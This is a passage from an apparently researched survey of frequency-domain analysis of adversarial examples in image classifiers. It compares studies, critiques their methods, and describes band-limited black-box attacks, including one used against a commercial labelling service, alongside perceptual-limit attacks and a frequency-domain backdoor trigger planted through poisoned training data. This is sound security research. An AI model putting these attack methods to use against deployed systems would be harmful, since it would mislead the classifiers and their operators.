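Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so a twentieth of the coefficients was enough to learn most of the task, while networks trained on the high-frequency part did little or no better than chance. The comparison puts high frequencies at a disadvantage, because those networks were trained without the broad shading that dominates ordinary images. Yin and colleagues also filtered the test images, which is a fairer test of whether high frequencies carry information about the label. Together, the two experiments suggest that both ends of the spectrum carry such information, and that what networks learn from the low end transfers better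 to ordinary images.

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. Against an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations' energy was spread evenly over the frequencies, which is high-frequency only relative to photographs. Summaries of such a spectrum can easily mislead, because in an image 32 pixels wide only about 8% of the coefficients lie within radius 5 of the centre of the spectrum, so a perfectly even spread puts 92% of the energy outside that radius. Against an adversarially trained network, the same attack produced perturbations with spectra much like those of natural images.

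The heat maps show a similar pattern. Ordinary networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when random noise of fixed length was confined to a small square around the zero frequency.

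### The pattern depends on the training images

Maiya and colleagues objected that most of the evidence for the high-frequency view came from CIFAR-10. They repeated the measurements on ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet. During PGD attacks on each network, they computed the gradient of its highest score with respect to the perturbation and averaged the DCT of that gradient over the validation images. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient was concentrated at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. For ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks, it was concentrated at low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training.

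They also tested how much training depends on each frequency band. They numbered the 64 frequencies of the 8×8 block DCT from low to high, divided them into four bands and trained networks while randomly deleting a fixed share of one band. With 90% of the lowest band deleted, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

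Krishnamachari and colleagues found much the same contrast by filtering the test images given to normally trained networks. Their ImageNet networks covered 25 randomly chosen classes. They kept only frequencies within radius 37 for ImageNet and radius 5 for CIFAR-10, which is roughly the lowest third of the range in each direction. This lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 7 points and the CIFAR-10 network's by 76.

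| Measurement | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient during a PGD attack (Maiya and colleagues) | Mostly high frequencies | Low to middle frequencies |
| Accuracy lost after training without 90% of the lowest band (Maiya and colleagues) | About 2% | About 35% |
| Peak of the gradient on clean images (Krishnamachari and colleagues) | High frequencies | Middle frequencies |
| Accuracy before and after removing all but the lowest third of the range (Krishnamachari and colleagues) | 94.9%, then 18.6% | 84.6%, then 77.2% |

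The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy collapsed even though the low frequencies held enough information to classify most of the images. A network that Krishnamachari and colleagues had trained to be most sensitive to low frequencies classified 78.3% of the same filtered images correctly. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 produces a network that relies on fine detail.

Maiya and colleagues found that the pattern still followed the dataset when they shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and trained new networks on them. Image size could otherwise have explained the pattern, because an 8×8 block covers a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but only a twenty-eighth of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet image. The same block frequency therefore describes much larger parts of the scene in CIFAR-10. The pattern also held for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and for ℓ2 attacks.

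Results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, are further evidence against the explanation based on image size. SVHN images are as small as those of CIFAR-10, but Krishnamachari and colleagues found that networks trained on them are most sensitive to low frequencies. When they trained networks on copies of CIFAR-10 corrupted with severe noise, strong blur or heavy JPEG compression, the networks' sensitivity shifted towards lower frequencies, although the classes and image size stayed the same. These corruptions obscure or remove fine detail, which makes it less reliable for predicting the label.

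Maiya and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not generally shift a network from high to low frequencies, because outside CIFAR-10 the network already favours low frequencies. But Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on every dataset they tried, including ImageNet, where ordinary networks are most sensitive to middle frequencies. So adversarial training does seem to cause a shift on ImageNet, but from middle to low frequencies rather than high to low.

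The claim about energy follows largely from the claim about sensitivity. PGD steps in a direction set by the gradient, so its perturbations should have roughly the same spectrum as the gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues confirmed this. When they altered a network to be most sensitive to middle frequencies, PGD produced perturbations concentrated at those frequencies. The spectrum of a PGD perturbation is therefore mostly evidence about the network under attack, and only weak evidence about adversarial examples in general.

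### Short filters and fine detail

Two networks trained on the same images can use different frequencies. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the difference to the short filters of convolutional networks, which are often only 3 pixels wide.

Their explanation uses the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which says that a pattern confined to a small area must be spread over many frequencies. A short filter therefore responds to a wide range of frequencies, and only a long one can select a narrow band. For example, a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels leaves a flat row unchanged and reduces a row that alternates between +1 and −1 to a third of its strength. A filter that averages 31 pixels reduces the alternating row to about 3%.

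The principle alone shows only that short filters have a broad response. A three-pixel filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, for example, blocks the alternating row completely but still passes half of a wave that repeats every four pixels. To link short filters to high frequencies, Caro and colleagues start from an existing result for linear convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the image. Training such a network favours a weighting of the pixels that uses few frequencies, but the result doesn't establish which ones. Caro and colleagues prove that shortening the filters in a linear network concentrates more of the weighting's energy at high frequencies. For the nonlinear networks used in practice, they rely on experiments.

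In one experiment, networks learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images using filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide. The share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights fell as the filters widened, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. Other networks had equally short filters but used separate weights at every position instead of applying one filter across the whole image. They had less high-frequency energy than the networks that shared filters, both in their weights and in the perturbations that PGD found. The high-frequency energy therefore depends on sharing filters across positions as well as on filter width.

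The difference between architectures still depends on the dataset. It largely disappeared on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail. Convolutional networks seem to use high frequencies more than other networks do, but only when those frequencies are informative.

The clearest demonstration is an experiment in which researchers added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and confined the patterns to low, middle or high frequencies. A network that learned to detect the patterns could reach nearly 100% accuracy. The figures below are for three-layer linear networks, which reach around 40% without the patterns. They come from an earlier version of the work, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020).

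| Network | Clue at low frequencies | Clue at middle frequencies | Clue at high frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional, short filters | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Short filters, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, filters as wide as the image | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

The clues differed in strength from band to band, so only results in the same column can be compared. In the middle and high bands, only the convolutional network with short filters found nearly all of the signal.

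The frequencies in a network's learned weights match those in its adversarial perturbations less closely than theory suggests. For a linear network under an ℓ2 budget, the weights fix the gradient, so the weights and perturbations should have matching spectra. In their linear networks, however, Ortega Caro and colleagues measured rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35 between the two spectra, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of frequencies. They suggest that an attack needs only some of the directions that a network uses, since it can stop as soon as the label changes.

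Ortega Caro and colleagues ran the same ℓ∞ PGD attack on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including fully connected, convolutional and transformer designs. The architecture changed which frequencies the perturbation used, but at the perturbation budget they used, the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, then repeatedly combines information from all the patches. It has almost no convolutions, so if the small, shared filters of convolutions cause the preference for fine detail, transformers should show less of it.

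Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. Perturbations against the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet-18. The step in which the transformers read the image patches still works like a convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies.

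Caro and colleagues compared publicly available networks on ImageNet by the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was highest for purely convolutional networks, lower for transformers, and in between for hybrids of the two. As the theory predicts, transformers with patches 32 pixels wide had lower-frequency perturbations than those with patches of 16 or 8.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found a different pattern when they measured gradients on ImageNet. A vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the convolutional network InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low ones. ResNet-18 was sensitive across the spectrum, though less so at the highest frequencies. The results may differ because this study used the gradient on clean images and the other used finished perturbations, and patch size may also have contributed. Still, the claim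 that convolutional networks use high frequencies and transformers use low ones describes at best a tendency with exceptions.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared CNNs and ViTs by attacking images using every frequency, then passing both the original and the attacked images through a low-pass filter. They gradually widened the filter to find the cutoff at which the attack began to harm classification.

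When given only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were almost as accurate on attacked images as on the originals. As the filter widened, accuracy on the attacked images rose to around 40%, because more of the picture was visible, and then fell to zero as the damaging frequencies were included. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images at low frequencies, and the gap widened quickly. Chen and colleagues saw similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four attack methods, including PGD and AutoAttack. They conclude that attacks do their damage at middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and at low and middle frequencies in transformers.

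They also swapped frequencies between attacked and original images, which, unlike filtering, doesn't remove useful content along with the attack. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked image caused most of the errors in an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of them in an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

These experiments show which frequencies an existing perturbation relies on, but not which ones a new perturbation could use. An attacker who expects a low-pass filter would not put energy into the frequencies it removes. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. Their results support this only for attacks computed without the filter, and even against those attacks the best accuracy was about 40%.

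### Does frequency reliance explain robustness?

Adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies and are more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether this reliance causes the robustness, using networks whose robustness came from another source. Earlier researchers had trained these convolutional networks to classify ImageNet pictures while also pushing their internal representations to resemble activity recorded from one of seven regions of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to later regions, which are more involved in recognising objects, were harder to attack.

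Shao and colleagues attacked each network with PGD at a budget of 4/255 and measured how much of the perturbation's energy fell in each octave, a band whose upper limit is twice its lower limit. They state frequencies in cycles per image, where one cycle equals two of the half-cycles used earlier for the DCT. They were particularly interested in the band from 28 to 56 cycles because earlier work had found that people rely on a similar band to recognise objects. A network's robustness correlated strongly with its change in perturbation energy relative to the baseline network.

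| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlations alternate in sign, so they don't show a simple preference for low over high frequencies. The sample is also small, with seven brain-matched networks and a few controls.

The researchers then trained new networks to favour particular bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of the waves outside the chosen band, which preserves the strength of each wave but destroys the edges and shapes that the waves form together. They measured the resulting perturbations and confirmed that the networks relied more on the intended band.

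Networks trained to favour the band from 28 to 56 cycles were easier to attack than the baseline, and scrambling more images made them more vulnerable. This suggests that reliance on that band did not cause the robustness. Favouring both this band and the one below 3.5 cycles also reduced robustness. Favouring low frequencies alone left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly, even though it shifted the networks' frequency profiles much further than brain matching had. In a reverse test, scrambling only the band from 28 to 56 cycles reduced robustness, but by less than scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles.

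A correlation of 0.98 was therefore a poor predictor of what happened when the researchers changed the band directly. They suggest that reliance on certain frequencies is a by-product of learning representations more like those of the brain. Knowing which frequencies a network uses does not identify the features it relies on, because many different features share the same frequencies, and some are more fragile than others. Scrambling part of the training data may also have effects besides changing the band the network relies on, and these could account for some of the lost robustness. The experiment is still much better evidence about cause than a comparison of spectra.

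### Attacks confined to one band

Yin and colleagues concluded from their heat maps that a network can be most sensitive to high frequencies and still be easy to fool at low ones. Ordinary networks were fragile at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who searched among low frequencies should find errors easily. On ImageNet, some waves, each added alone at a strength of 24 (about 27 grey levels), cut accuracy to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the pictures. This attack needs no access to the model, but the waves are plainly visible.

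To find subtler perturbations, Maiya and colleagues ran band-limited PGD at one block frequency at a time, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. Higher-frequency attacks succeeded more often on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but less often on adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training made the networks more robust at every frequency without changing the overall ranking of frequencies. The band most vulnerable to attack therefore depends on both the dataset and the training, as the gradient does.

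Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on the larger datasets at the perturbation budgets they used. For ImageNet, this weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that such perturbations are a lesser concern because people can see them. Low-frequency attacks matter especially against adversarially trained networks, whose remaining sensitivity is concentrated at low frequencies.

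## Attacks built on frequency coefficients

Band-limited PGD is an ordinary attack with a frequency filter added. Other attacks rely more heavily on the frequency coefficients. An attacker can search a few thousand coefficients instead of every pixel, target frequencies that a defence protects poorly, limit the change to each frequency by how noticeable it is to people, or rescale and delete frequency components already in the image. Small perturbations work in all of these attacks, but each attack measures size differently, so the published success rates are hard to compare.

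### Searching fewer numbers

A black-box attacker cannot see the model's gradient and must find a harmful direction by trial and error. If the attacker adds random noise of fixed ℓ2 length across d coordinates, the typical change in the loss is, to first order, proportional to the length of the gradient divided by √d. Restricting noise of the same length to d′ frequency coefficients that hold a share p of the gradient's squared length multiplies this change by √(p·d/d′).

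Suppose an attack changes only the d′ lowest-frequency coefficients out of d, and these hold a share p of the gradient's squared length. A white-box attack then changes the loss by only √p times as much as an unrestricted attack of the same size, but a random search benefits from the restriction once p exceeds d′/d. For the lowest 1/64 of the coefficients, that threshold is less than 2%. If they held 10% of the squared length, random noise confined to them would change the loss about 2.5 times as much as noise of the same size spread over all the coefficients. Restricting a random search to low frequencies can therefore help even when most of the network's gradient is high-frequency.

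Guo and colleagues measured the white-box cost of the restriction with an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation of an ImageNet picture.

| Coefficients the attack could change | Images fooled | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Lowest 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Lowest 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| Lowest 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

With 1/64 of the coefficients, the attack still fooled the network on every image, but its perturbations were about 1.6 times as long. For a linear classifier, that ratio would mean those coefficients held about 40% of the gradient's squared length.

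Guo and colleagues then adapted two black-box attacks. One of them, the boundary attack, needs only the label the model returns. It starts from a random image that the model mislabels and moves it towards the original. At each iteration it adds random noise, pulls the result slightly closer to the original, and keeps the new image only if the model still gets it wrong. Guo and colleagues drew the noise from low frequencies, choosing how many to use for each image. They counted an attack as successful when the root-mean-square change fell below about 8 grey levels. Among successful attacks on a ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

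Part of this saving is unrelated to frequency, because the original attack queries the model twice per iteration, while the low-frequency version keeps its noise step size fixed and queries once. Halving the original attack's query count to adjust for this leaves a saving of about 1.8 times.

The second attack estimates the gradient by querying the model's loss on many randomly perturbed copies of the image. It gives a cleaner comparison because Guo and colleagues changed only the noise, restricting it to the lower half of the frequencies in each direction. The median number of queries for targeted attacks fell from 22,389 to 12,444, again a factor of about 1.8, and the share of attacks that succeeded within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

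The low-frequency boundary attack also worked against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. In the published example, it changed the top label from "dog breed" to "close-up", and the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The pixel version had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries. On ImageNet, JPEG compression and coarser pixel values both stopped the pixel version but not the low-frequency one, even though the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

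These savings come from leaving coefficients out. A white-box attacker who keeps them all gains nothing from the change of basis alone, because the inverse DCT of the coefficient gradient is the pixel gradient. In *Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose an attack that computes one step from the pixel gradient and another from the coefficient gradient converted back to pixels. The attack first updates the pixels where the two steps have the same sign, then computes a new gradient and updates the rest.

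In a plain iterative attack the two steps should be identical, and the results fit this. With a perturbation limit of one grey level and five iterations, adding the comparison to PGD or a similar plain attack raised mean success over nine ImageNet networks by only about 0.2 points. The increase was 5.7 points for an attack that randomly resizes the image and 18.9 for one that smooths the gradient, since resizing or smoothing can make the two steps differ. The gains therefore probably come from combining two different gradient estimates and from the extra gradient computation in each iteration, rather than from information available only in the frequency domain.

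### Low frequencies and adversarially trained models

Guo and colleagues' results leave open whether low frequencies matter or whether any small set of coefficients would do. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by confining the same attack to equal-sized sets of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They used an iterative gradient attack with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step. This attack had won a 2017 competition on attacking and defending ImageNet classifiers, and their targets included the four best defences from that competition. Each defence applies a cleaning step, such as a trained denoiser or random resizing, before passing the image to a classifier, which in these tests was the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet model then available.

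Attacks restricted to low frequencies outperformed those restricted to every other set of frequencies of the same size, so the smaller search alone does not explain the benefit. However, they outperformed the unrestricted attack only when the target was a defended model.

| Attack | Low-frequency version compared with the unrestricted one |
| --- | --- |
| White-box, ordinary model | Worse |
| White-box, adversarially trained model | Better with one step or a specific target label; about equal with ten steps and any wrong label |
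| Computed on the adversarially trained model, then used against it with a cleaning step added | Much better |
| Transfer from other models to defended models | Better for any wrong label; both versions largely failed to produce a specific one |
| Transfer between ordinary models | No better |

The unrestricted attack did much worse on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones, but the low-frequency attack did about as well on both. Sharma and colleagues infer that adversarial training had removed weaknesses at other frequencies but left most of those at low frequencies. The cleaning steps added almost no protection against the low-frequency attack, which succeeded as often against the winning defence as against the same model without the denoiser.

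With a budget of 16/255, people could see the perturbations in these tests whenever the attack kept 128 or fewer frequencies in each direction, though they could still recognise the picture. Unrestricted perturbations within the same budget were imperceptible. In the narrowest band that Sharma and colleagues tested, the fastest wave takes about nine pixels to complete half a cycle, so the perturbation can raise or lower every pixel in an 8×8 block together. A shift of 16 grey levels changes the block's constant coefficient by 128, which is 3.7 times the perceptual limit that Deng and Karam set for it. If each pixel's shift had a random sign, the coefficient would typically change by only about 16.

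A fixed ℓ∞ budget lets low-frequency attacks make more visible changes than other attacks, which explains some of the apparent gap in the defences. Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training helped at every frequency on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The two studies used different networks as well as different budgets. The training may protect against small low-frequency perturbations but fail against larger ones.

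The gap did not appear on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network with a budget of 8/255, the success rate of white-box attacks fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies in each direction to 37.0% with eight and 26.5% with four. The network mislabelled 12.9% of the images without any attack. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small images have too narrow a range of frequencies for the effect to arise.

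### Limits set by what people notice

Deng and Karam limit the change to each block coefficient using a model of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer can notice. The model assumes a particular screen brightness and a viewer 60 cm away. They double the model's thresholds, so changing even a single coefficient by the full limit may be noticeable.

Their attack looks for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that fools the network on most images. They computed it from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. The fooling rate below is the share of images whose predicted label changed.

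| Network | Pixel limit of 10 | Perceptual limits, middle frequencies | Perceptual limits, middle and high | Perceptual limits, all frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |

The perceptual limits also allow a much larger total change. Moving every pixel in a block by 10 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 80. Moving every coefficient by its own limit gives 188, and moving only the middle frequencies by theirs gives 110. The higher fooling rates therefore come partly from the larger allowed change, most of it at frequencies where people are less sensitive. Whether this advantage is unfair depends on whether the attacker must keep the change numerically small or only avoid being noticed.

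Deng and Karam judged visibility from example images, and describe the patterns at middle and high frequencies as nearly imperceptible and the pattern over all frequencies as about as visible as the pixel-domain pattern. The same pattern may be easier to see on an image with a large smooth area, because the same limits apply to every block of every image.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, adapt the limits to each image, allowing larger changes where nearby texture hides them. Ten volunteers viewed pairs of clean and attacked images for two seconds each and scored the quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). For each of three transfer attacks, the researchers tuned the frequency version until its mean success rate on six other networks at least matched that of the original, which had a pixel budget of 14.

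| Base attack | Success, pixel version | Success, frequency version | Score, pixel version | Score, frequency version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step | 27.8% | 29.8% | 1.79 | 3.79 |
| Iterative, with momentum | 38.6% | 39.5% | 2.12 | 3.80 |
| Iterative, with random resizing | 49.5% | 50.5% | 2.15 | 3.58 |

A version that sets perceptual limits on pixels instead of coefficients scored between 2.9 and 3.2, so most of the improvement came from taking perception into account, and the frequency domain added another 0.4 to 0.9 points. With the attacks matched on an automatic measure of image quality instead, the frequency versions' success rates were 10 to 13 percentage points higher than the originals'. The volunteers' scores still fall short of 4, the rating for slight distortion, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word for these images.

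The mean success rates combine a drop on some targets with a rise on others. For the attack with random resizing, switching to frequency limits lowered success on the three ordinary networks from 66.9% to 55.2% and raised it on the three adversarially trained ones from 32.1% to 45.8%. As in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, replacing the usual pixel attack helped mainly against networks trained to resist it.

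Wang and colleagues use the perceptual limits differently from Deng and Karam. Their algorithm multiplies each coefficient's gradient by its limit and by a common factor, but does not clip the total change to the limit. This favours changes that people notice less, but does not guarantee that the perturbation stays below any threshold.

### Rescaling and removing waves

An attacker can also rescale the frequencies already in an image instead of adding a pattern to it. *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions* (Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard, 2023) introduces MUFIA (Multiplicative Filter Attack), which converts each block of the brightness channel into frequencies and multiplies each frequency by its own factor. Every block gets the same set of factors. A factor above 1 strengthens a frequency, and a factor below 1 weakens it.

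Multiplying the coefficients makes the perturbation depend on the image. Raising a coefficient of 200 by a tenth adds 20, but a coefficient of zero stays at zero, so the attack can change only the brightness of a blank wall. The results look like ordinary blur, sharpening or changes in lighting. Machiraju and colleagues therefore use the attack to look for natural conditions in which a classifier would fail.

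MUFIA has no fixed budget. It searches for factors that turn the network's scores away from the correct label, and adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the original coefficients and the new ones. This penalty is small for some large changes. Halving every pixel of a grey image halves every coefficient and leaves the angle at zero, so darkening the image this way incurs no penalty. Blur incurs little, because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. For example, deleting the two highest-frequency waves from the row 100, 110, 130, 160 incurs a penalty of less than 0.001. The blurring and changes in brightness that the attack found therefore reflect its penalty as well as the networks' weaknesses.

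Machiraju and colleagues tested networks that score well on a standard benchmark of common corruptions such as noise, fog and blur.

| Images | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on common corruptions | Accuracy under MUFIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 95.3% | 73.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CARD, a set of heavily pruned networks | 96.6% | 92.8% | 38.7% |
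| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet | DeiT-B, a vision transformer | 81.4% | 67.6% | 6.7% |

CARD and DeiT-B had the best published results on the corruption benchmarks for their datasets, but their robustness to random corruptions gave them limited protection against a corruption chosen for the network and the image. The attacked ImageNet images differed from the originals by 0.20 to 0.24 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Common corruptions average about 0.13 and reach at most about 0.45, so the attack's changes are clearly larger than a typical adversarial perturbation.

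AdvDrop, which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2021, only removes information from an image. Jin and colleagues describe it as discarding some of a clean image's details in the frequency domain. In the four-pixel row, dropping the k = 2 wave, whose coefficient is 10, changes the pixels by −5, 5, 5 and −5. The image's content limits the change, because the attack can't remove more of a wave than the image contains. The attack adds no noise that a filter could remove, and a defence that also discards detail can't restore what is missing.

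### The Gabor-frame attack

Many frequency attacks compute the gradient through a frequency filter but still limit the change in each pixel. Kouni and colleagues object that this limit does not match the transform, and build an attack that uses the same transform both to search for the perturbation and to limit its size. Their transform is a Gabor frame, which has more overlapping wave patterns than the image has pixels.

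Let Ψ be the matrix that turns pixels into frame coefficients, Ψ* its conjugate transpose and W a diagonal matrix of positive weights, one for each pattern. The weight is smaller for a pattern that overlaps more with the others, so that redundant patterns do not dominate the measurement. The attacker may use any perturbation δ that satisfies

δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where M = Ψ*WΨ

The axes of this ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of M, and each axis has half-length ε/√μ, where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The attack can therefore change the image more in directions that have less effect on the weighted frame coefficients.

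Each iteration has two stages. The attack first takes the steepest step for this budget, which follows M⁻¹∇ instead of the pixel gradient ∇ and so leans towards the long axes. If the result falls outside the ellipsoid, the projection replaces it with the nearest point inside, measured in ordinary ℓ2 distance:

Π(δ) = (I + 2λM)⁻¹ δ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is the one positive number that puts the result on the surface. If M has complex entries, the formula uses its real part. The attack finds λ by bisection. Along an axis with eigenvalue μ, the projection divides the perturbation by 1 + 2λμ, so it shrinks the perturbation most along the short axes.

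For example, with two pixels, ε = 1 and eigenvalues of 4 and 0.25, the ellipse has half-lengths of 0.5 and 2. A perturbation of (1.5, 2) lies outside it. With λ = 0.5, the projection divides the first entry by 5 and the second by 1.25, which gives (0.3, 1.6). This point lies on the boundary, since 4 × 0.3² + 0.25 × 1.6² = 1. Projecting onto an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 would instead divide both entries by 2.5 and give (0.6, 0.8).

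Kouni and colleagues prove this formula and describe the attack as the solution to an optimisation problem. Their proof covers the step and the projection, but the attack may still miss the strongest perturbation in the ellipsoid because a network's loss can have many local maxima. PGD may fail in the same way with other budgets.

They compared the Gabor attack with AutoAttack and a Fourier version of PGD, both limited to ε per pixel. The Gabor attack and AutoAttack succeeded about equally often on the model used to compute the perturbation, but the attacks differed in how well they transferred to other models. The table gives the mean success rate over pairs of different models. The "defended" models come from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and most of their defences build on adversarial training.

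| Target models | ε for the pixel attacks | Gabor frame | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 4/255 | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.4% | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, defended | 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, defended | 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

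Kouni and colleagues attribute the advantage to the frame, which they argue fits the patterns in natural images and captures sensitivities that different networks share. This explanation holds only if the three attacks had comparable budgets.

### Whether equal volume is a fair comparison

An ellipsoid and a cube have no common ε, so Kouni and colleagues scaled the ellipsoid until its volume equalled that of the cube of pixel changes up to ε. With n pixels, the ellipsoid's own budget is then

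√(2n/πe) · (πn · det M)^(1/2n) · ε

where e is the base of natural logarithms and det M is the product of M's eigenvalues.

If M were the identity, the ellipsoid would be a sphere. For one colour channel of a 224×224 image, the formula gives a radius of about 108ε. The corners of the cube lie 224ε from the centre, and pixel attacks tend to end up near corners because they push many pixels to the limit. Measured by total length, the sphere would therefore allow less than half as much change as the cube. But it would also let the attacker put all of the change into a single pixel, which at ε = 4 grey levels could change by 434, more than the whole range from black to white.

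For an ellipsoid, equal volume fixes only the geometric mean of the axes. If an attacker lengthens 1,000 of the 50,176 axes tenfold, the others need to shrink by only 4.6% to keep the volume the same. The attacker can then make perturbations ten times as long in 1,000 directions, and needs only one good direction. Equal area is a reasonable compromise in two dimensions, but in 50,000 dimensions equal volume places almost no limit on the longest axes.

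The published settings suggest that the ellipsoid's axes are very unequal in length. For a row of 224 pixels, the frame has 448 patterns. Half are copies of one smooth bump as wide as the row, one centred at each pixel, and the other half are the same bumps with the sign flipped at every second pixel. A wave that rises and falls several times under a bump this wide almost cancels out. The frame therefore responds strongly to rows that are nearly flat or that alternate at nearly every pixel, and very weakly to frequencies in between, where the ellipsoid is longest.

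Doubling the perturbation budget ε raised AutoAttack's transfer success on defended ImageNet models from 30.9% to 41.6%, but raised the Gabor attack's only from 63.4% to 63.5%. On defended CIFAR-100 models, the Gabor attack did slightly worse with the larger budget. Something other than ε, perhaps the step size or a ceiling on how often such perturbations transfer, therefore seems to have limited the Gabor attack's success rate, which makes a budget of "4/255" a poor guide to how strong the perturbations were.

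Kouni and colleagues could have settled the matter by reporting the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of the perturbations. Instead, they give SSIM scores, which measure structural similarity between images, for individual examples. The Gabor attack scored higher than both pixel-limited attacks in those examples, so it may well have been less visible, but a few examples cannot establish this for the whole test set.

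The choice of baseline attacks also affects the comparison. AutoAttack is designed to measure the robustness of the model it attacks, and a perturbation that barely crosses that model's decision boundary may not cross another's. The momentum and random-resizing methods that Sharma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used are designed to transfer between models, and would be harder to beat.

The 63.4% figure is good evidence that models defended within a pixel cube remain easy to fool outside it, which fits the earlier point that adversarial training covers only the set of perturbations used in training. It is much weaker evidence that a Gabor frame finds better perturbations than other methods of equal strength. When visibility is the attacker's main constraint, matching attacks by human scores, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a more direct comparison. Plotting success against measured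 perturbation size in more than one norm would show whether an advantage depends on the choice of budget.

### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a weakness, called a backdoor, instead of searching for one. The attacker adds the same small amounts to a few frequency coefficients in some of the training images and gives those images a chosen label. A network trained on this data may learn to connect the added pattern, called a trigger, with that label. The attacker can then add the trigger to any picture to obtain the label. The network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so a normal accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

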